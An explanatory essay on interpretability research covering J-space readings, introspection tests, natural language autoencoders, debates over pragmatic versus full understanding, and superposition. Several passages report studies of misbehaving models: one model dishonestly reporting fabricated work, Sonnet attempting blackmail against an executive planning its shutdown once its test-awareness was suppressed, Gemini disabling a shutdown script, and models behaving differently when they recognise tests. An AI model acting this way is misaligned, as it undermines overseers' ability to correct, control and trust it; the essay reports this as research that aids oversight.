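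Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the space of activations, and about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. The J-space consists of the activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and give the next token in the last few. In the layers between, they often name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

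### What the J-space does, and what happens outside it

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the J-lens detects "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In the two-number example, this swap would turn (1, 2) into (2, 1), which means "ant" in that layer. Sonnet's answer changed to "6".

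The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate fact, picking each replacement at random from the same category. After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that fits the replacement in 70% of trials, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%. These rates are more informative than the selected examples from attribution graphs, although the researchers already knew the intermediate step in each question.

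The "spider" direction might have contained a little of "8", so the swap could have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to identify the animal first, then use it to find the number.

The readings also show why a short calculation doesn't need a chain of thought. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, before the model has written anything. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, over a range of layers. Sonnet's performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. The written steps apparently did work that the J-space would otherwise have done, which is good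 evidence that they contributed to the answers.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations, but it strongly affects what the model can say. The researchers took the vectors for a range of concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variation, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport and name it. When they replaced only the inside part with that of another sport, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the outside part at the same strength.

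Other abilities hardly depend on the J-space. When researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French", Sonnet identified a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Suppressing the J-space also barely affected Sonnet's ability to judge sentiment or find answers in a text, though its performance on translation, summaries and multi-step questions fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

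A reader of the J-space sees much of what the model uses for deliberate reasoning but very little of what makes it fluent. Some of the link with speech exists because the lens is designed to find directions that promote words. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token. Swaps of number words often failed, for example, and the researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that the lens misses. The 10% therefore measures what this lens can read, and other methods might put more of the activations into words. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's own models.

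### Asking a model about its own state

A model's reports about itself are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Introspection experiments address this by adding a known concept to the model's activations and asking the model what it detects. In earlier experiments, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that models can sometimes report the content of vectors that researchers have added (cited in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

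Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this test. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added nothing to the activations and began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". When they added the "lightning" direction to the activations for the user's message, the model reported lightning. It did not say the word earlier in its reply, so the addition made the concept available to report and did not simply force the model to say the word.

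Across 100 concepts, the model named the added one in most trials. The researchers then disabled the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that copy J-space content from one position to another. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, whereas disabling the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. The reports therefore depend on a specific route from the concept to the words, which is a reasonable minimum requirement for calling them reports. However, the "elephant" answer shows that a model can claim to detect an added concept when nobody has added one.

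Naming an active concept is also much easier than describing a process. In one experiment, Sonnet either continued text with line breaks, breaking lines at about the right width, or gave the length of a line. Swapping the J-space directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the length it gave from 46 to 65 but didn't affect where it broke lines. The model evidently uses one representation of length to break lines and another to answer questions about length, so its descriptions of its own processing can be wrong. Similarly, a model that adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit could still describe carrying the one, since textbooks explain addition that way.

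A model may also defend a choice it didn't make, as people sincerely do when someone switches their choice without their noticing. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs. They then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. The J-lens showed a prominent "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the option the researchers had given it. Its arguments were therefore poor evidence of what it would have chosen. When the reply instead began with a factual mistake or an obviously wrong claim about another person's preference, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

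What a model is disposed to say can still be connected to what it does. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on its replies to them. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, with role-play scenarios, suppressing them reversed only part of the improvement. These results support the view that a model's self-description is related to its processing, but they also mean that developers who train a model to talk about itself in a certain way may change the processing they want to learn about.

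### Training a model to write the description

The J-lens produces lists of words, which can be hard to interpret. When Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, for instance, the lens returned "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". A reader can only guess from this list that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. Other researchers therefore train a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in sentences.

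One approach, LatentQA, trains the model to answer questions about activations. Researchers start from conversations that contain a known instruction. In one, a user asks the assistant to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The researchers give the model an activation from this conversation and ask how the assistant engages the user, and training rewards an answer that mentions such paradoxes. Later models of this kind, known as activation oracles, are first trained on a simpler task, such as reproducing the text that led up to an activation.

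Training of this kind needs activations whose content is already known, so nobody can be sure that the answers remain correct for other activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a query about electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also use the wording of a question to produce a plausible guess.

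The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study and works as follows:

1. Take an activation from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Insert it into the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of the vector for a word. The verbalizer writes a description of four or five short passages.
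3. Give only this description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which outputs a vector.
4. Measure the distance between this vector and the original activation. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small one.

The last step doesn't require the description to be readable. In early experiments, some autoencoders began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

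The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the reconstructions divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If those averages are 3 and 10, the score is 0.7. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The method takes a lot of compute because each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder works nearly as well on lightly retrained versions of its model, which would save some of that compute.

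The descriptions have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

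Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and "carrots" to "cheese"), ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" in only about half the attempts, and some of the lines were odd.

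That edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd numbers much more common. The edit named no number, so this is better evidence that the descriptions had captured something the choice depended on. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

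### What a good reconstruction leaves open

A high score proves that a description contains enough information for the reconstructor to tell one activation from another, but Šekrst and Geld argue that it doesn't prove the description is true. In their example, a description states that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction. The second could then be replaced with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

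A description can also be true without explaining how the system produced its answer. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, so they would score equally with an idealised reconstructor that recovered only Texas from each. But only the first explains how Texas enters into the answer "Austin". Swapping Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku tested this role directly.

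In an extreme case, a description merely quotes the text the model read. The model computed the activation from that text, so repeating it may be enough to rebuild the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64. An autoencoder whose verbalizer received the activations for those 12 tokens scored about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. According to the paper, this quoting isn't a major problem at present, because the descriptions did no worse on its other evaluations. But a score of 0.6 or 0.7 is clearly possible without any account of what the model is doing.

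The two copies could also score well by using a secret code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

A more serious problem is that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text, such as naming a historical source that a passage on Korean history never mentions. People can catch these by reading the passage. Claims about the general theme are more often right than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at several positions are more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the method rewards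 closeness to the right vector rather than truth. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, which supports their interpretation.

Claims about the model's own processing are harder to check, and the researchers did not include them when they tested individual claims. The verbalizer's initial training may even encourage such claims. It used summaries that Claude wrote when asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text, so the verbalizer learned to write like someone guessing at a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read the descriptions for themes and to confirm any hypothesis by another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is least useful for hidden goals and deception, where there is no known right answer to compare with in a real model.

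Still, people can test some claims about hidden states by checking their consequences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so. Descriptions of its activations referred to being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, as one would expect if the descriptions were right. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only tracks artificial wording would change in the same way, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model believes it is in a test.

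Gurnee and colleagues went further with Sonnet 4.5 by changing its internal state and observing its behaviour. In their scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Sonnet's J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. Suppressing the directions for such words reduced that figure to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The written remarks about a test therefore reflected something that influenced the model's behaviour, whether or not "belief" is the right word for it. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, but the experiment did not test whether those reasons caused the refusals.

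## The view that complete understanding is the wrong standard

Some philosophers and researchers think critics ask too much when they fault mechanistic interpretability, readable designs and self-description for leaving part of a network's processing unexplained. One argument is that nobody completely understands human decisions either. Another is that a partial account can be enough to answer a person's question. Others would instead look for understanding in the laws of training that all networks share. Someone can accept any one of these arguments without accepting the rest.

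### Human decisions are opaque too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their choices and instead report causes that seem plausible.

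Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use such evidence to question the worry about opaque algorithms. They suspect that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. For example, a judge has to give reasons for a sentence, but nobody asks for a record of her brain activity. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* applies the comparison to research, arguing that because people can't explain in detail how they make their own decisions, it would be ambitious to expect a complete step-by-step account of an AI system of similar complexity.

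Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to be concerned that they should be more transparent.
3. So the concern is a mistake.

The first premise is plausible in some respects. Anyone with access to a network can rerun it on the same case with one detail changed, whereas a shopper can't choose again as if for the first time. The second premise is much weaker, because if judges and networks are equally opaque, that could just as well be a reason to want more transparency from both.

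People also have safeguards against human error that don't carry over to machines. They know from experience which mistakes other people tend to make, and those mistakes vary from person to person. An applicant whom one loan officer refuses on a whim can try another bank, but if every bank uses the same network, its quirk will count against the applicant everywhere.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. The philosopher Uwe Peters replies that giving a reason can influence a person's later decisions. A manager who says that she promotes people for reliability will often try to live up to that commitment, partly because her staff can hold her to it. Her statement may therefore be a decent guide to her next decision even if it describes her last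 one poorly. When a program attributes a loan model's refusal to the applicant's low income, the explanation does not make the model any more likely to rely on income next time.

This difference exists for most explanation software. It may be smaller for language models, since training Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own answers about honesty also made its reports more honest. But the developers had to do that training, and stating a reason in a conversation does not by itself change a model's weights.

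### Explanations that suit a question

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen define transparency as a relation between a thing, an audience and a purpose. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a loan model is transparent without saying to whom and for what. An applicant may want to know whether paying off a debt would change the decision. A regulator may want to know whether refusals depend on race, and an engineer may want to know which part of the model to repair. A printout that in principle contained all three answers might still be useless to the applicant.

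Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that which level of explanation matters most depends largely on what researchers are trying to do. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple event, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Similarly, an account that helps to control an AI model's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception.

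An explanation that suits its purpose still has to be true of whatever it covers. An investigation at Google DeepMind shows that a limited explanation may be enough, though some things can remain uncertain. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the system would shut down before it finished them. The model could disable the shutdown script and sometimes did, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This raised the question of whether it was trying to preserve itself.

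The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They ended the investigation without examining the model's activations. The result is good evidence that the conflict between instructions mattered, and a developer can use it to fix the prompt. It is weaker evidence that nothing like self-preservation was involved, since a model with a slight tendency to avoid shutdown might also obey a clear order.

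### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

The shutdown study is one of the examples in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The essay explains why the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had earlier led the study that showed how a small network adds numbers on a circle.

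The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own, and listed obstacles it expected to persist. When researchers delete one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the deletion doesn't clearly show what the deleted part did. Methods that rewrite activations as combinations of readable features leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Models also increasingly depend on long chains of thought, randomly chosen tokens and outside tools, so the process to be explained is much longer than one pass through the network. The team saw no sign that models designed to be readable would become cheap enough to replace the most capable ones. It did not rule out that complete reverse engineering could eventually work, but considered it one of several bets.

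The team's main example of a better approach comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, fell to 0%. But Sonnet had also become much better at recognising tests, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The researchers compared its activations on a pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%, and the researchers did not need to know how Sonnet recognised a test. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, emphasises that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

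Google DeepMind recommends measuring progress by "proxy tasks" of this kind, which researchers can attempt on current models and which resemble a problem they expect with future ones. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. It judged them mainly by how few features they used and how accurately they reproduced the activations, but later decided that it had learned little from these scores, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

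A proxy task can test understanding. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and had other teams, who didn't know the goal, try to find it. Proxy tasks can also mislead. In the essay's example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception.

### The case for ambition

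In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, argues that researchers should keep aiming for full understanding. Gao compares partial methods to finding a software fault by adding print statements, where each experiment reveals a little and the overall picture may be wrong. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which shows the program's internal state and can expose several false assumptions at once. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be honest or could be waiting for a chance to deceive.

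Gao also thinks that people need to know why a fix works to tell when it will stop working. Someone who repairs a program by changing settings until the fault disappears doesn't know which later change will bring it back. Likewise, the subtraction worked on Sonnet, but without knowing how Sonnet recognises tests, researchers can't tell whether it will work on the next model. Google DeepMind would answer that they can find out by trying it, and that experience with Sonnet is among the best evidence available about future models. That is reasonable if a failed fix is easy to notice, but a model that recognises tests in a new way might simply appear well behaved.

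One reader replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable. If it means that a person can answer any question about a system, no person can hold that much detail. If the person may look up the relevant details for each question, they still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, which brings back all the other details. Gao could settle for strong evidence instead of proof, but then the reader saw little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic. (The same reader wanted most of this research to continue, because it seemed more likely to apply to very different systems.)

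Gao admits that full understanding has no rigorous definition and might be impossible. He proposes to make progress by passing increasingly strict tests. One test replaces a network's activations with the values a written explanation predicts and measures how much performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests Gao and others can devise.

In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another reader objected to choosing research by its expected benefits, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team conceded that undirected curiosity might produce the biggest discoveries and that its own members disagreed about how much of it to allow. It claimed only that interpretability already had too much of such research relative to its value. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to allocate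 researchers, and neither side can settle that by argument alone.

### Laws of training

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019 that people can understand a trained neural network far more easily through the architecture, objective and learning rule that produced it than through its weights. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can specify a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They suggested that neuroscientists might likewise have more success studying how brains learn than what each nerve cell does.

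In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say they believe that general laws of deep learning are beginning to emerge, and they call the future theory "learning mechanics". They see the main obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can record every weight at every step of training. Physicists face a similar obstacle with gases, and they relate pressure to temperature and volume without following each molecule.

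One law concerns the size of the steps that training takes. Suppose a network has a single weight, θ, whose best value is 0, and that its error is ½sθ². The number s, the sharpness, measures how steeply the error curves upwards. With a step size of η (the learning rate), each training step changes the weight to

θ − ηsθ = (1 − ηs)θ

If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so a weight that starts at 1 goes to −0.5, then 0.25, and approaches 0. If s is 25, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so it goes to −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps moving further from 0. The boundary between these two behaviors is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

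When researchers train real networks on all their data at each step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. One might instead expect training to keep well below that boundary or to fail on crossing it. Simon and colleagues describe an explanation for the plateau, in which the weights begin to swing back and forth and the swings push them towards flatter regions, lowering the sharpness again. It is less clear why the sharpness rises to begin with in realistic networks.

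Other laws are already useful to designers. Within a family of networks, the average error on new data falls as a power of the computation used in training. If the exponent were −0.05, ten times as much computation would reduce the error by about 11%. Designers can also use theory to set up networks so that the best learning rate hardly changes with width. They can then find that rate on a small network and use it for a large one.

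These laws explain why training succeeds and how much a larger network will gain, but not why a network rejected a particular loan application. The counting network and the detector network for boxes and cylinders have the same architecture, and both have zero error on the four objects, so training on those objects with the same objective and learning rule would change neither. A description of the architecture, objective and learning rule therefore fits both equally well, even though they give different outputs for the purple block with rounded edges. The starting weights and the data would determine which network results, but generally the only way to use that information is to run the training and inspect the resulting network.

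Simon and colleagues accept most of this. They want predictions about averages rather than guarantees for the worst case, and they expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They hope it will support mechanistic interpretability, as physics supports biology. The networks that add numbers provide some precedent. Those with fixed attention used the "pizza" method, so knowing a network's design can help predict which mechanism to look for.

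### A failure that a partial account misses

A rare failure is the hardest case for all of these arguments. Suppose some objects have a scratch, so that x3 is 1 for a scratched object and 0 otherwise, and that a network consists of the detector network with one more hidden unit:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

The new unit is active only for scratched red boxes, which get the label 1 instead of 0. One unit still detects red cylinders and another still detects blue boxes. That account predicts every other output, and deleting either unit has the expected effect. If one object in a million is a scratched red box, a test on 10,000 random objects has about a 1% chance of including one. A machine that sorts 100 million objects will mislabel about 100 of them.

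Knowing that human sorters also make mistakes doesn't help us find this machine's mistake. A law about average error doesn't help either, because one mistake in a million hardly changes the average. Someone who thinks explanations depend on their purpose can say that the account was good enough for ordinary sorting but not for certifying that the machine never fails. This is consistent, but it means accepting that some purposes require knowing about the whole network.

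A partial account of a network is enough for a guarantee about the whole network if it comes with a limit on what the unexplained part can do. Suppose the output weight of the third unit were 0.3 and the machine assigned the label 1 to any output above 0.5. The unit's activation can't exceed 1, so it could add at most 0.3 to an output, and an inspector could certify the labels without knowing what the unit detects. Such limits are much harder to get for large language models. For example, the reconstruction error of the substitute network for Claude 3.5 Haiku is an average, so it does not limit how far the unexplained part could change a particular answer.

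Partial methods can still improve the odds, even without a guarantee. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, alongside other techniques. If each attempt is independent, such a monitor would have a one in a thousand chance of missing a concept three times in a row, provided it can recognise that concept. But it would never detect the other 10% of concepts, however often they occurred. These gaps may not be random, because developers who train a model until a detector stops responding may teach it to hide the behaviour from the detector, as another reader of Gao's essay warned.

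The Sonnet experiment shows the value and limits of partial methods. It exposed misaligned behaviour that ordinary tests had missed completely. However, it only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate could be higher than 8%, and Google DeepMind notes that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out in such experiments. The researchers also knew what to look for, and nobody can choose a pair of prompts to find the direction for a failure they don't suspect. Complete reverse engineering would in principle find such a failure, but no existing technique comes close to achieving it. Meanwhile, developers can limit the damage from unsuspected failures, for example by requiring a person's approval before a system does anything irreversible.

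## Do a network's parts each have one meaning?

Studying a network part by part is only worthwhile if the parts mean something individually. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which made many researchers doubt that individual parts have their own meanings. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

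When a neuron responds to both cats and cars, an investigator can't tell from its activity which one the network has detected. Its weights are ambiguous too. If it has a positive weight to a later neuron, that neuron might be using it as evidence of cats, of cars or of both. If ten neurons, each with two meanings, feed into another neuron, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to pick one meaning for each of the ten.

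### Five features in two numbers

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer from 2023, illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. If the concepts are dog, apple, heart, boat and lamp, and their directions are spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, then "dog" is (1, 0), "apple" is (0.31, 0.95) and "heart" is (−0.81, 0.59).

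A later layer reads how active a feature is by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. If only "dog" is active, its reading is 1. The reading is cos 72° = 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for each of the other two features.

| Active features | Dog | Apple | Heart | Boat | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
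| Dog | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dog and apple | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

ReLU units with a bias of −0.4 correctly set every reading in the first row to 0 except the one for "dog". In the second row, they identify the right features but overstate both. They fail in the third row, where the only reading they leave above 0 is the one for "apple", which isn't active.

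The scheme is therefore tolerable only if few features are active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 2% of the cases where any is active, and only half of the possible pairs cause the failure in the third row. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together 81% of the time.

Real networks have many more dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 0.016. A network could store far more than 4,096 features there with little interference, as long as only a small share of them are active together.

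The example also shows why superposition discouraged people from studying neurons. The second neuron's activation is 0.95 for "apple" and 0.59 for "heart", so someone who examined it alone would call it an apple-and-heart neuron. But any other order of the five features around the circle would have worked just as well, so they would learn nothing about how the network treats apples or hearts from the fact that the two share a neuron.

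### Recovering the features with a second network

If features overlap like this, an investigator first has to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do so. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer under study, so that each hidden unit can stand for one feature. Given an activation vector x, it calculates

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The list f contains the activation of every feature, and each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction. The vector x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the biases b and c to minimise

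|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its size. (Designers fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions long and the activations tiny.)

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the autoencoder has already found the five directions in the example. If only "apple" is active, the autoencoder can rebuild the vector exactly with "apple" at 1, for a penalty of 0.1, or with "dog" and "heart" both at 1.62, for a penalty of 0.32. The lower penalty favours "apple", which is correct. Now suppose "dog" and "heart" are active instead, at 1 each. The correct description has a penalty of 0.2, but "apple" at 0.62 gives the same vector with a penalty of only 0.06, so the objective favours the wrong description. In both cases it favours the description with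 fewer active features, which is reliable only when features are rarely active together.

In 2023, Anthropic applied the method to a deliberately simple language model with 512 neurons and found, among others, a feature for "God". The Texas and California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a similar method. Swapping them changed the model's answer, so at least some learned features correspond to something a model uses.

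By 2024 and 2025, the method looked worse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that different teams obtained different dictionaries for the same model. Even two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce substantially different features. The features were also vaguer than their labels. A "God" feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the dictionaries generally worked no better than simpler methods.

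Some features are missing from the dictionary altogether, and the reconstruction error contains whatever the autoencoder leaves out. Chris Olah, who led the work on InceptionV1, has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

Other features split. Suppose a model represents a poodle by adding a "dog" direction and a "curly coat" direction at right angles to it. Using both features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, but using a single "poodle" feature that points halfway between them incurs only 1.41λ. A large dictionary may therefore contain a "poodle" feature and leave its "dog" feature at 0 for poodles. Anyone using the "dog" feature to find dogs would then miss the poodles.

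The most worrying result is from 2025, when researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features scored about as high for readability as those from trained models. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word. Readable features can therefore reflect the text more than anything the model has learned, and a high readability score is weak evidence that someone has found the model's own mechanisms.

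### Counting neurons instead

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned features have the advantage over neurons that researchers had assumed. They found that MLP neurons, the ordinary neurons that each layer of a language model contains alongside its attention step, are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. In a sparse basis, a small share of the units is enough to account for what the model does.

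They used this finding to trace circuits directly in the neurons, using gradient-based attribution. In its simplest form, this method multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the output would change if that activation changed slightly. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a rate of 4 gets a score of 2, while one with an activation of 3 and a rate of 0.1 gets 0.3. The investigator keeps the highest-scoring neurons and tests whether they control the behaviour.

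This approach needs no substitute network, so it has no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues cite Smolensky for the point that concepts need not line up with neurons, and reply only that some representations in neurons are readable anyway. Their result doesn't establish that each neuron has one meaning. Even a circuit of only ten neurons has 1,024 possible interpretations if each neuron responds to both cats and cars.

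### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper about InceptionV1 and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published on 15 October 2026, he argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition, including his own work, and that people can understand most neurons directly. He calls this a working hypothesis.

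He starts with the cat-and-car neuron. He looked again at the images that activate it most, searching for one thing they might share, and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and that round shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

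The label "V shape" does more than list the inputs that activate the neuron. It is shorter than "cats and cars" and fits more of the evidence. A person who believed the label "cats and cars" would expect no response to a flame or the corner of a pool table, but the neuron responds to both. This matters because a vague enough label might unify anything, and the Dreyfus brothers had pointed out in the 1980s that a unit always has a meaning if one is willing to list all the inputs that activate it.

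The V-shape explanation may still be incomplete. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying that the neuron detects only a V shape. A direct test would compare its responses to round-faced cats with its responses to V-shaped objects that aren't cats. If it responded more to round-faced cats than to equally round-faced dogs, the V shape would not fully explain what it detects.

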